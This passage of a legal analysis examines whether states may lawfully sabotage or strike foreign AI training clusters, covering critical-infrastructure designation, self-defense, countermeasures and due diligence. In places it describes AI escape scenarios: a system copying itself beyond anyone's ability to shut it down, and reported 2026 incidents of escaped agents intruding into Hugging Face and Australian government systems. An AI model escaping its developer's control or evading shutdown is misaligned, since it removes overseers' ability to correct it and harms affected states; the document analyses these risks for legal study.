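Designation as critical infrastructure may achieve little even in a strong case like the power-grid scenario, where the victim is a government-owned electricity company designated under domestic law. The Cyber Law Toolkit still calls it controversial whether the attack violates sovereignty, because nothing broke and the effects were reversible. Those who see a violation point out that the government had to send emergency responders and generators, which took away part of its ability to conduct its own affairs. Stopping a private training run would not require that kind of emergency response,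 so this argument would not apply.

### What a designation could still change

If State B listed its developers as critical infrastructure before any attack, the listing would be some evidence that it depended on them. Courts and other governments tend to trust a statement made in advance more than one made afterwards. That evidence could help show that a shutdown exceeded Germany's threshold. Some scholars think that an intrusion violates sovereignty only if the harm is more than trivial. Kurosaki similarly argues that a state's decision to control the export of model weights is at least evidence that losing them is not trivial.

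This is fair, but a designation is limited evidence, because a government writes its list for its own purposes and a list of whole categories shows little about any one company. The British designation covers data centers in general, and most people would hardly notice if one of the less important ones stopped for a week. State B would have stronger evidence if it recorded which hospitals, banks or agencies use a particular cluster and how long they could manage without it.

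A designation might also matter at the higher thresholds. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an operation must destroy something to count as an armed attack, and some thought that severe effects on critical infrastructure could be enough without destruction. On that minority view, it matters whether a model that runs a country's payments is critical infrastructure. It is unlikely to matter for a lost training run, because the effects would not be severe enough under either label. (A designation could also help State B to resist a plea of necessity, which fails if the sabotage seriously impairs an essential interest of its own.)

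#### Governmental functions

The Tallinn Manual's second ground for a violation of sovereignty protects government functions, and listing a company as critical infrastructure does not make its research one of them. But sometimes the government that lists the company also starts to rely on its machines.

A Russian decree of November 2026 requires the owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). A government commission will decide when the state needs it. If State B had a similar law and ran its tax system on the reserved machines, shutting down the whole data center would interfere with tax collection, even if State A was targeting a commercial model in the next room. If the reserved machines were idle, the shutdown would not interfere with a government function. The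 legal difference depends on what the government is doing with the computers, and merely having a right to use them is probably not enough.

The Russian decree also lets the commission authorize the use of data centers abroad, with the consent of the Federal Security Service. If one of these centers were attacked, the host country could complain of a violation of its territory, and Russia could complain of interference with its governmental functions.

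American agencies depend on private developers too. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions the armed forces' use of AI for planning and targeting, and border control is also a clear governmental function. If State A disabled a model that border officers needed, the United States could make an argument that did not depend on CISA's list of sectors, although it would first have to accept that sovereignty is a rule. The argument would not extend to the developer's next model, because no agency is using it yet.

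#### Protection and reporting

A designation's most immediate effects are domestic. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the United States, designation gives companies access to federal help, often free of charge, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Russia relies more on the threat of penalties, since an owner who protects a facility badly may lose control of it. Both approaches are the kind of protection expected under norm (g).

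Reporting duties may help State B's legal case more than critical infrastructure status itself does. When State A covertly corrupts a training run, the developer may notice odd activity on its network and keep quiet to avoid alarming investors. If the law requires the developer to report the incident, State B's investigators can look for evidence while it still exists. Without evidence, State B cannot attribute the operation or show that it caused the training run's poor result, so it has no practical claim under any theory of sovereignty.

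Closer supervision has a disadvantage for State B. If it inspects its developers and receives their incident reports, it will find it hard to claim later that it did not know what they were building. If a developer's project then harms other countries, those countries can more easily argue that State B knew of the risk and failed to take reasonable steps.

#### Political cost

State B warns other governments how it would see an attack on a developer when it publicly lists that developer as critical infrastructure. If State A then attacks, it cannot easily claim that it misunderstood, and State B's allies may find it easier to agree on sanctions. In the Pax Silica declaration, a US initiative of December 2025 that now has 24 signatories, governments committed to protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", as Kurosaki reports. A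 signatory could cite that commitment when asking the others for help, although the declaration does not specify which rule of international law an intruder would break.

The warning also limits the government that issues it. If the United States announced that AI developers were critical infrastructure and off limits, and American hackers then corrupted a Chinese company's training run, China would quote the announcement. That would embarrass the United States but have little legal effect, since the United States could reply that only China decides what is critical in China. A state that wants to keep the option of sabotage, as MAIM recommends, therefore has a reason to protect its developers at home without making a general statement about AI developers at the UN.

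### A training cluster and a hospital cluster

Suppose State B has two clusters of the same size. One only trains new models, and the other runs a model that most of the country's hospitals use to read scans and decide which patients need urgent care. State A shuts both down for three weeks without damaging anything.

At the training cluster, the developer loses three weeks and perhaps some of the work in progress. The sabotage may well violate sovereignty under an effects test, because it kept machines from working. It is probably not an intervention unless State B's government was relying on the project, and it is almost certainly not a use of force. These answers would not change much if State B had listed the cluster as critical infrastructure. The listing would be some extra evidence that the loss was substantial, but norm (f) would still probably not apply.

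After the hospital cluster is sabotaged, doctors have to read every scan themselves, and some patients wait too long. If people die as a result, the operation has physical effects outside the data center, so Germany would consider a violation of sovereignty highly probable. The British government also gives shutting down hospital computers as an example of disruption that may be a prohibited intervention. Depending on how many people are hurt and how directly, the operation could even be a use of force. All of this would be true even if State B had not listed the cluster as critical infrastructure.

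The missing designation would matter somewhat more for norm (f), because the norm protects critical infrastructure and each state decides what counts as critical. But almost every state includes hospitals, and State B could say that State A had attacked its health service by attacking the computers the service runs on. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American critical infrastructure is rapidly coming to depend on AI for its core functions. If they are right, more and more AI clusters will have this indirect protection without any new designation.

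If the hospitals can switch to another provider within an hour, the outage is only a nuisance, but State B's own laws may prevent the switch. After Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, an insurance platform in the United Arab Emirates needed regulatory approval to move its work abroad, according to a Reuters account that Jabbour cites, because local rules required the data to stay in the country. State A could argue that such rules caused part of the harm. This is not a strong defense, since rules on where medical data is kept are common and State A could have found out about them, but the argument gives State B a practical reason to allow emergency exceptions.

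Given State A's motive, the comparison also suggests that designation may do little to prevent safety-motivated sabotage. A state that fears a future model will usually want to stop the training cluster. It has much less reason to attack the hospital cluster, whose model is already in use and has known abilities.

### If everything is critical

A government that wanted to protect its AI industry might be tempted to list all of it as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a sector that includes model design, training, weights, data centers and the power generation built on site for them, specialized chip design, chip factories and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It argues that an attack on one part could spread to the rest, and that no company can defend against this alone.

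The objection to a broad critical infrastructure label is that it no longer shows which facilities a country cannot do without. Germany treats a target's critical status as a possible indication of a sovereignty violation, but that status is useful as an indication only if it separates important targets from unimportant ones. If State B has listed every company that rents out a few racks of chips, State A can reasonably answer that the listing doesn't show that the company it attacked was important. Russia's decree already has this problem, since its catch-all clause is, on Morgan Lewis's reading, broad enough to cover a vast range of businesses.

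Long lists of critical infrastructure also leave a government with fewer resources for each item. Johnson reports that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for designation too, and quotes a former homeland security official who expects agencies to fight over which would lead on AI. By contrast, GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director wants to rely less on broad sectors and concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm.

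Critics told Boguslaw that designating the AI industry as critical infrastructure would mainly help companies and federal agencies exchange information about Americans who oppose the industry. Supporters would say that a designation is meant to help them share information about threats, but the more broadly the sector is defined, the more kinds of protest could count as a threat to it.

A shorter list would be better evidence of what State B needs, and other governments would be more likely to respect it. But an enemy could use a public list of the most important clusters to choose targets, and State A might treat everything left off as fair game, even though the 2021 UN experts said that omitting something does not condone attacks on it. State B could reduce the first problem by publishing the criteria and keeping the addresses secret. If the criteria were about services that the public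 already relies on, they would exclude most clusters that only train new models.

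## Could self-defense justify destroying a dangerous AI project?

A government that bombs a foreign data center because it fears the model inside will almost certainly claim self-defense. That claim fails under the law as most states understand it, because training a model is not an attack. But some lawyers and governments accept that a state may strike first when waiting would leave it defenseless, and the United States used similar reasoning in 2026 to defend its war against Iran.

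### What Article 51 requires

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and other states may help if it asks them to. A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

Customary law also requires force used in self-defense to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if diplomacy and other peaceful means are unavailable or have already failed (Finucane, *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Just Security, 2026). In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called this requirement "strict and objective", so a sincere belief in the danger is not enough. (The plea of necessity is a separate excuse with its own tests.) Force is proportionate if it does not exceed what the state needs to end the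 attack.

State A would have trouble meeting these conditions even if it had a right to defend itself. It would first have to ask State B to stop the training run, or show that asking was hopeless. If it could ruin the run by corrupting some data, a missile strike would be unnecessary. If the developer kept copies of the weights in three other countries, destroying one data center might not remove the danger, so the strike would be hard to call necessary.

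A state that secretly burns out a developer's chips also cannot meet its duty to report to the Security Council without revealing the sabotage. In *Nicaragua*, the Court said that the lack of a report can be a sign that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense.

### How early a state may act

Read literally, Article 51 lets a state respond only once an attack has begun, and some governments still read it that way. The United States and several others also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. The classic test for imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that supplied Canadian rebels from the American side of the border until British forces crossed and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

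Rule 73 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 also allows self-defense against an imminent attack. Most of the experts thought a state may act, even if the attack is not about to happen, when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waits. In their example of malware planted in a victim's systems, an attack may be imminent if the intruder has decided to use the malware, but not if the intruder is only acquiring the ability to attack later.

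Preventive force goes further by targeting a capability that a rival may misuse one day, even though the rival has not decided to attack. Finucane writes that the US government has never adopted this theory. The Bush administration came close in its 2002 security strategy, which favored acting against emerging threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. But it justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

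| Approach | What State A must show | A model still in training |
|---|---|---|
| After an attack | An armed attack has begun | Not met |
| *Caroline* formula | An attack is about to happen and leaves no time for other measures | Not met |
| Last opportunity (most Tallinn experts) | The attacker is clearly committed, and State A cannot defend itself later | Met only if someone has decided to attack |
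| Preventive force | A rival may misuse what it is building | Perhaps met, but few states accept this approach |

### The case for striking during training

State A could take most of its argument from a footnote about nuclear weapons in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memo by the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. Rubinstein argues that self-defense cannot require a state to wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. The last effective opportunity to protect civilians would come before that government obtained the weapon, so a duty to wait would make self-defense futile.

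In some respects, the argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for a missile. Someone has to launch a missile, and the threat of retaliation may deter them. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might act without orders or warning, and might copy itself to so many computers that nobody could shut it down. If it could do this as soon as training finished, other countries would have to stop it before then, while the model was still at a known location. In that case, a state that waited for an armed attack would be too late to defend itself.

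A government could make this argument sincerely, and it would be strange if the law of self-defense required a country to accept its own destruction. But the argument assumes that the harm would be an armed attack and that State A can know it is coming.

### Whether building a model is an armed attack

Few lawyers have applied the law of self-defense to AI development itself. Corn and Jensen did so in their summary for the Lieber Institute and nearly ruled out self-defense as a justification.

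The law on nuclear weapons supports the view that developing a dangerous AI model is not an attack. In 1996, the International Court of Justice declined to hold that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force, as Finucane notes in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*. If a state can own a weapon designed to destroy cities without threatening anyone, a company's unfinished model is hard to call an attack.

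State A would have a much better case if State B had decided to use the model as a weapon. Suppose intelligence shows that State B's leaders have ordered a system that will disable State A's nuclear forces, have set a date for the operation and are moving troops. The training run is then a step in an attack that State B is committed to, and State A could meet the Tallinn majority's test if it has no later chance to stop the attack.

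The fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that a rival with superintelligence could dictate terms, is vaguer than the fear of an armed attack. A state could gain that much power without deciding to use force, and it may get its way without using any. Striking its AI project in advance would be a preventive use of force.

### Accidents and loss of control

Many people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI do not expect anyone to order it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) considers the related question of whether a state breaks the prohibition on force when an AI system it deploys causes destruction that nobody intended. The few writers who have looked closely at intention mostly say no, because they think the state must intend to use force against its victim, but Buchan thinks intention is irrelevant.

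Writers disagree about an incident in 1999, when an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the prohibition on force, and some writers take this to suggest that a mistaken attack does not breach it. Buchan notes that China called the bombing an attack and a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. Katie Johnston, writing on the armed attack threshold in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention either. The *Oil Platforms* judgment gives Buchan and Johnston less support, because the Court thought it relevant that nobody had shown that a mine was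 laid with the specific aim of harming American ships.

Even if Buchan and Johnston are right, their argument concerns AI that states use. The conduct of a private developer's runaway model is not attributable to State B unless State B directed or adopted that conduct. Even if State B failed to supervise the developer, that failure is not an armed attack. Governments have treated earlier technological disasters the same way. No government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it when the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe in 1986. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada sought compensation from the Soviet Union.

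One could object that a runaway system, unlike fallout, might choose its targets. If it deliberately shut down another country's power stations, it would resemble an attacker much more closely, and the law has not yet dealt with an attacker that is neither a state nor a group of people. A government whose citizens were dying would surely not wait for lawyers to agree on how the law applies, and other governments might well accept its response. But that government would be responding to an attack under way, whereas a model in training has not done anything yet.

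### Imminence when experts disagree

A state that uses force has to show that its claim of self-defense is justified, as *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues about Israel and the United States. This would be very difficult for a state that attacked an AI project. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Although a 5% chance of extinction is a very good reason to negotiate a treaty, it is not evidence that an attack is about to happen.

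State A could reply that the worse the possible harm, the less certainty the law should require. The Rubinstein memo supports this to some extent. It says that any judgment of imminence should take account of a weapon's destructive power, the other state's conduct and the likelihood of later opportunities to act. It cites principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012 to address attacks by non-state actors. These factors are sensible, but they help a state judge how soon an enemy will attack, and self-defense would still require an enemy.

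State A would also have to explain why this training run, rather than the next one, is its last chance. Researchers do not agree on which model, if any, will be too dangerous to stop, so a worried government could claim every year that its last chance had come. Hendrycks and Khoja, in defending MAIM, also argue that rivals would probably have months or years to react, which is hard to reconcile with State A's claim. If they are right, sabotage is easier to plan but less urgent, and State A has more time for diplomacy.

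Grimal and Pollard (2023), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, suggest that AI could help with such forecasts. In their view, an AI system could lawfully authorize force against a grave threat that is not imminent if it calculates that acting sooner will cause less harm. In their example, a system in 2021 assesses a threat that may not materialize until 2029. A state relying on ordinary reasoning could hardly call force in 2021 a last resort. Grimal and Pollard think force could qualify as one if the system authorized it, because the system would have calculated every move in between, as a chess engine does, as well as the aftermath. They call this conclusion controversial and accept that current law does not generally allow such early action.

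The proposal concerns AI that decides whether to use force, not attacks on AI developers. If states adopted it, however, State A could cite its own AI system's forecast of disaster to justify attacking State B's AI project. State B could not easily check the forecast, and the system might have been trained to confirm State A's suspicions. The chess comparison is also weak because both players can see the whole board, while rivals in AI often cannot tell what the other side is building. It would also be odd to rely on an advanced AI system's judgment to justify bombing a data center on the grounds that advanced AI cannot be trusted.

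### Osirak

The closest precedents for attacking a dangerous technology before it is ready involve nuclear facilities. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly complete Iraqi reactor. Israel claimed self-defense, saying that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons to use against it and that bombing the reactor after it started up would spread radiation over Baghdad. The argument for striking an AI model during training is much the same, since the attacker wants to act before anyone deploys it.

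The Security Council rejected Israel's claim that its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defense. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. Finucane quotes the American view at the time that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to injure or even destroy another state is not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. That reasoning applies directly to an AI model targeted only for what it might be able to do.

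State A could point out that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while no international inspectors visit AI developers. This difference is real, but there is no comparable treaty on AI, so State B has not broken a promise either.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel used similar arguments on June 13, 2025, when it attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists. It told the Security Council that Iranian attacks were imminent and that it had acted in the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. On June 22, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities and called this collective self-defense of Israel. American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier that year that Iran was at least a year from putting a nuclear weapon on a missile and had not decided to build one. Opinio Juris argues that Israel's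 attack was illegal because Iran had not launched an armed attack, and that the American claim therefore failed too.

On February 28, 2026, the two countries began a much larger campaign. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) presented the campaign as the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way. The letter said that peaceful measures had been exhausted, and that any assessment of whether the threat was imminent had to account for Iranian hostility since the seizure of the US embassy in 1979.

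In the memo, published on April 21, Rubinstein argued that the conflict had never ended, so the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, or that force was necessary and proportionate. He cited a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, about the war against Islamic State. As Finucane points out, Egan had claimed only that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess *imminence* before each action.

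Finucane also argues that the memo confuses two bodies of law. An armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, but it does not give either side a right to start a new attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and this did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. President Trump had also declared the 2025 war officially over, and the Omani mediators expected talks with Iran to continue the week after the United States attacked. These are strong objections, and the prospect of more talks especially weakens the claim that the attack was necessary.

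A ceasefire paused the war on April 8, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026), but it did not hold everywhere. Times of Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026) reports that Iran invoked Article 51 to justify retaliating after American strikes on southern Iran in June. If State A struck a data center, State B would probably also invoke Article 51 to justify retaliating, and with a better legal claim.

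### Whether the strikes have loosened the rule

Governments reacted less firmly than they had in 1981. At the Security Council's emergency meeting in June 2025, several states, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, doubted or denied that the American bombing was lawful, and only Israel clearly supported it. After the February 2026 strikes, Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part but avoided judging whether the strikes were legal, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. The Republic reported that Russia, China and Spain criticized the strikes. In a letter described by The Jerusalem Post, more than 100 international law experts called the war a clear violation of the UN Charter.

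Political support is weak evidence of a new rule, since Canada and Australia could want to stop an Iranian bomb without believing that Article 51 allowed the war. The United States said it was already in a conflict that Iran had started, rather than claiming a general right to preventive force. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within a rule tends to confirm the rule, even if the exception does not apply. The footnote in the Rubinstein memo comes closest to a new doctrine, but it is one government's view and concerns nuclear weapons in the hands of a "rogue regime".

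The rule has therefore probably not changed, although a powerful state with cautious allies may now face weaker political consequences for breaking it. Khachatryan warns that other powers, including China and Russia, can use any precedent that governments accept. If the footnote's reasoning applied to AI, China could cite it to justify striking an American developer.

Applying the Iranian case to AI would still be a stretch. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and called for its destruction, and in June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. A government whose companies train large models has usually done nothing comparable.

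### When the developer's government is unwilling or unable to act

Suppose a private developer in State B causes an armed attack, or is about to. Its AI agents are destroying equipment in State A's hospitals, and people are dying. State B did not order this, so State A cannot simply say that State B attacked it. State A might instead rely on a disputed doctrine that allows force against a non-state group on another state's territory when that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat.

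Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* describes how this doctrine developed. Scholars trace it to the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state fails to stop them. Britain made a similar argument about the *Caroline* when its envoy, Lord Ashburton, complained that an American militia regiment had stood by while people fired on Canada from an American island.

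The doctrine's best-known modern use was against Islamic State in Syria. The United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia were among the governments that expressly relied on it, while Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador objected. Russia used the doctrine's language in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but rejected the doctrine in 2014 when the United States applied it in Syria. Critics particularly dislike that the state using force decides for itself whether the other government has done enough.

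The doctrine does not help State A before an attack is at least imminent, because it addresses where a state may use force, not whether that state has suffered an attack. State B's refusal to regulate its developers may therefore be reckless, but it does not entitle other states to use force against them. Escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but that break-in was far below the scale of an armed attack.

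Terranova focuses instead on terrorists and other non-state groups, which she expects to use AI as a weapon. She worries that poor countries will be unable to stop them, and that stronger states could then keep using force on those countries' territory. She proposes dropping "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test, so that only an unwilling government loses its protection. She also recommends more regulation of AI and investment in defenses against it.

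Under her proposal, State A also could not use this doctrine to strike in the hospital case if State B had tried hard to stop the agents and failed, even though State A's citizens were still dying. That seems too strict. Terranova's concern about poor countries is sound, but the leading AI developers are mostly in rich and powerful ones. If an uncontrollable system escaped, those governments might be no more able than others to stop it, and State B might even welcome help.

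### Consent and the Security Council

If State B wants help, State A needs no right of self-defense. State B can invite it to destroy a cluster, and the strike is lawful as long as State B's government gives valid consent and State A stays within the terms of that consent. International law does not require the developer's agreement, and that agreement alone would not make the strike lawful, though the company might have a claim against its own government for compensation. A government that had lost control of an AI system on its territory could well ask a country with better hackers or more suitable weapons to stop it.

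States could also consent in advance by treaty. They might agree not to train models above a certain size, and to let the other parties disable any cluster used to exceed the limit. There are some precedents for this kind of advance consent. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take "action" to protect the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, although Cyprus denied that "action" included force.

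An AI treaty would therefore need to specify who decides that a breach has occurred and what the other parties may do about it. It should also address withdrawal of consent, because lawyers disagree about whether a state's earlier consent can justify force when its current government objects. Some think no treaty can waive the prohibition of force in advance. A clause that allowed inspections and a remote shutdown first would create fewer problems than one that authorized missile strikes immediately.

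The other option is the Security Council, which can authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter if it finds a threat to the peace. The threat does not have to involve an armed attack or intent to harm. In 2014, for example, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could find that an AI project is also such a threat, order State B to suspend training and, if sanctions would be inadequate, authorize other states to destroy the data center. This would largely avoid the debate about imminence, because the Council may act against dangers that are still developing.

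But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the Charter does not require a permanent member to abstain from a Chapter VII vote about itself. Press TV's *Iran slams US attack on Larak as war crime* (2026) reports that Iran demanded Council action after an American strike on Larak Island around the end of August 2026. The United States can veto any resolution against itself. It could also veto one against an American training run, and China could do the same for its own companies. The Council is therefore likely to authorize a strike only if the developer is in a country that no permanent member wants to protect, or if the project frightens all five.

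## Countermeasures and necessity as excuses for sabotage

A government that cannot show it faced an armed attack has two other excuses for sabotaging an AI project. It can call the sabotage a countermeasure if the target state broke international law first, or plead necessity if sabotage was the only way to avert a disaster. Neither excuse is likely to succeed. The target state has probably not broken any rule by letting a developer train a model, and a government whose own companies are racing to build advanced AI has helped create the danger it cites in pleading necessity.

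### The conditions for a countermeasure

A countermeasure would be unlawful without the other state's earlier breach. Retorsion, by contrast, is unfriendly but lawful conduct such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. Article 22 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility recognizes countermeasures as an excuse, and Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions:

1. Earlier breach. The target state must have broken an obligation that it owed to the acting state. A sincere but mistaken belief is not enough.
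2. Purpose. The acting state must be trying to make the other state stop its breach or repair the harm. It may not punish.
3. Proportionality. The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how grave the breach was and which rights are involved.
4. Notice. The acting state must call on the other to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
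5. Reversibility. As far as possible, the acting state must choose a measure that lets it go back to respecting its obligation, and must stop once the other state complies.
6. No force. A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights.

Brazil doubts that all of this is customary law and notes that several states have criticized countermeasures because strong states can abuse them. Most governments that have addressed the subject accept the conditions, at least in outline.

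Covert sabotage has trouble meeting the conditions for countermeasures, whatever State B has done. If State A secretly corrupts a training run, State B does not know that anyone wants it to change its behavior, so the sabotage cannot persuade it to comply. Some governments relax the notice requirement for cyber operations. In the national positions collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures*, Costa Rica writes that a state may skip the procedural steps if they would defeat the measure's purpose, and Denmark writes that the steps may not always be feasible. Those are reasons to let State A act before it notifies State B, but hardly reasons to let it never give notice.

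Countermeasures must also respond to a breach that has already happened. Austria says a state cannot use them to justify planting "logic bombs" in foreign networks before a breach. On that view, countermeasures could not excuse the advance preparation that MAIM probably requires.

Proportionality is harder to predict. A 1978 arbitration arose after France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which would have cost Air France more than Pan Am had lost. The tribunal still accepted the response because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake as well as money.

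The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) concerned a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river through its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure. By taking control of a shared river, Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, which was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

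Because a countermeasure must be directed against the responsible state, targeting a company slightly complicates State A's case. State A can answer that it is suspending an obligation it owes to State B, namely to respect State B's sovereignty. Denmark accepts that countermeasures may sometimes target private parties. The location of the cluster matters more. If a reckless American developer trains its model in a Gulf state, a grievance against the United States does not excuse State A for violating the Gulf state's sovereignty.

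### Looking for an earlier breach

The first condition is the hardest for a safety-motivated saboteur to meet. AI research rarely breaches the rules on force or intervention, as Corn and Jensen concede in their summary for the Lieber Institute, and a private developer's conduct is attributable to State B only if State B directed or adopted it. The best remaining candidate for a wrongful act is State B's failure to restrain the developer.

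The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states arising from its territory. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and did nothing to warn the ships, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

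Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 apply this duty to cyber operations. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations. The Manual rejects a general duty to prevent them.

States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the African Union are among those that treat it as law, and the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* takes the same view. Israel says it is not a binding rule in the cyber context, and New Zealand is "not yet convinced". The Toolkit lists the United Kingdom and Canada among the governments that have described due diligence as a voluntary norm. A government that considers due diligence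 voluntary could hardly justify sabotaging a foreign developer on the ground that another state had failed to exercise it.

China wrote in 2021 that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine "national security or interests". This wording is unusually broad, as most governments refer to other states' rights. An American lawyer might cite it against China, but it comes from a paper on making new rules for cyberspace, and it is unclear how far China meant to describe existing law.

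Even where the duty binds, it does not readily cover a training run. According to the Toolkit, the duty concerns only acts that are contrary to the victim's rights and would have been unlawful if the host state had done them itself. State B breaks no general rule by training a powerful model in a government laboratory, so it does not breach this duty by letting a company do the same.

The duty fits much better once a system has escaped its developer's control. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems in 2026, an act contrary to Australia's rights was arguably under way from American territory. The United States could not have been expected to stop an intrusion it did not know about, and it is doubtful that the consequences were serious enough to trigger the duty. A second escape would be harder to excuse, because the duty also covers what a government should have known,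 and American authorities now know that OpenAI has repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing.

### Whether a risk is enough

State A wants to act before anything escapes, so it needs a version of due diligence that State B can breach before any damage occurs. Several governments reject that version. The Czech Republic says the duty arises only when the target state suffers serious adverse consequences. Canada expects states to stop operations that are ongoing or "temporally imminent".

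Ireland and Norway go further. Ireland says a state must act if it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful cyber activities, but a developer whose model might escape does not intend such activities. Norway links due diligence to the risk of cross-border harm from any hazardous activity, but denies that states have a general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

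Costa Rica's position helps State A the most. It recognizes a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimize the risk, and extends this duty to non-physical harm. The duty applies even if the activity that causes the harm is lawful, so State A would no longer have to identify a hostile act.

Costa Rica borrowed this duty from environmental law, where it is well established. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. Many researchers describe advanced AI in terms close to the second category. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence in regulating private companies' emissions. However,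 the 2001 articles concern harm through physical consequences, and no court has yet applied them to software.

They also require less of State B than State A would like. A government must assess a dangerous project, decide whether to authorize it, and notify and consult the countries at risk, but those countries cannot veto it.

The case law suggests that a state can breach these procedural duties before any harm occurs. In 2015, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant damage. By contrast, a state breaches a duty to prevent a particular event only if the event happens, as the Court said about genocide in 2007.

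State A's most plausible complaint is therefore that State B let the developer proceed without seriously assessing the danger to other countries. If State B did assess the project and reasonably concluded that it was safe, State A merely disagrees with that conclusion. Even a proven failure to assess would justify little in response, since in the road case the Court considered a formal declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy.

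### Catastrophic risk and the plea of necessity

Necessity does not require State B to have done anything wrong, so it is the more natural excuse for a state that fears what a developer is building. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, a state can invoke it against a danger that private parties created, without attributing their conduct to any government. Norway gives the example of an attack that passes through computers in a third country, where the victim may sometimes disrupt those computers even though this violates the third country's sovereignty.

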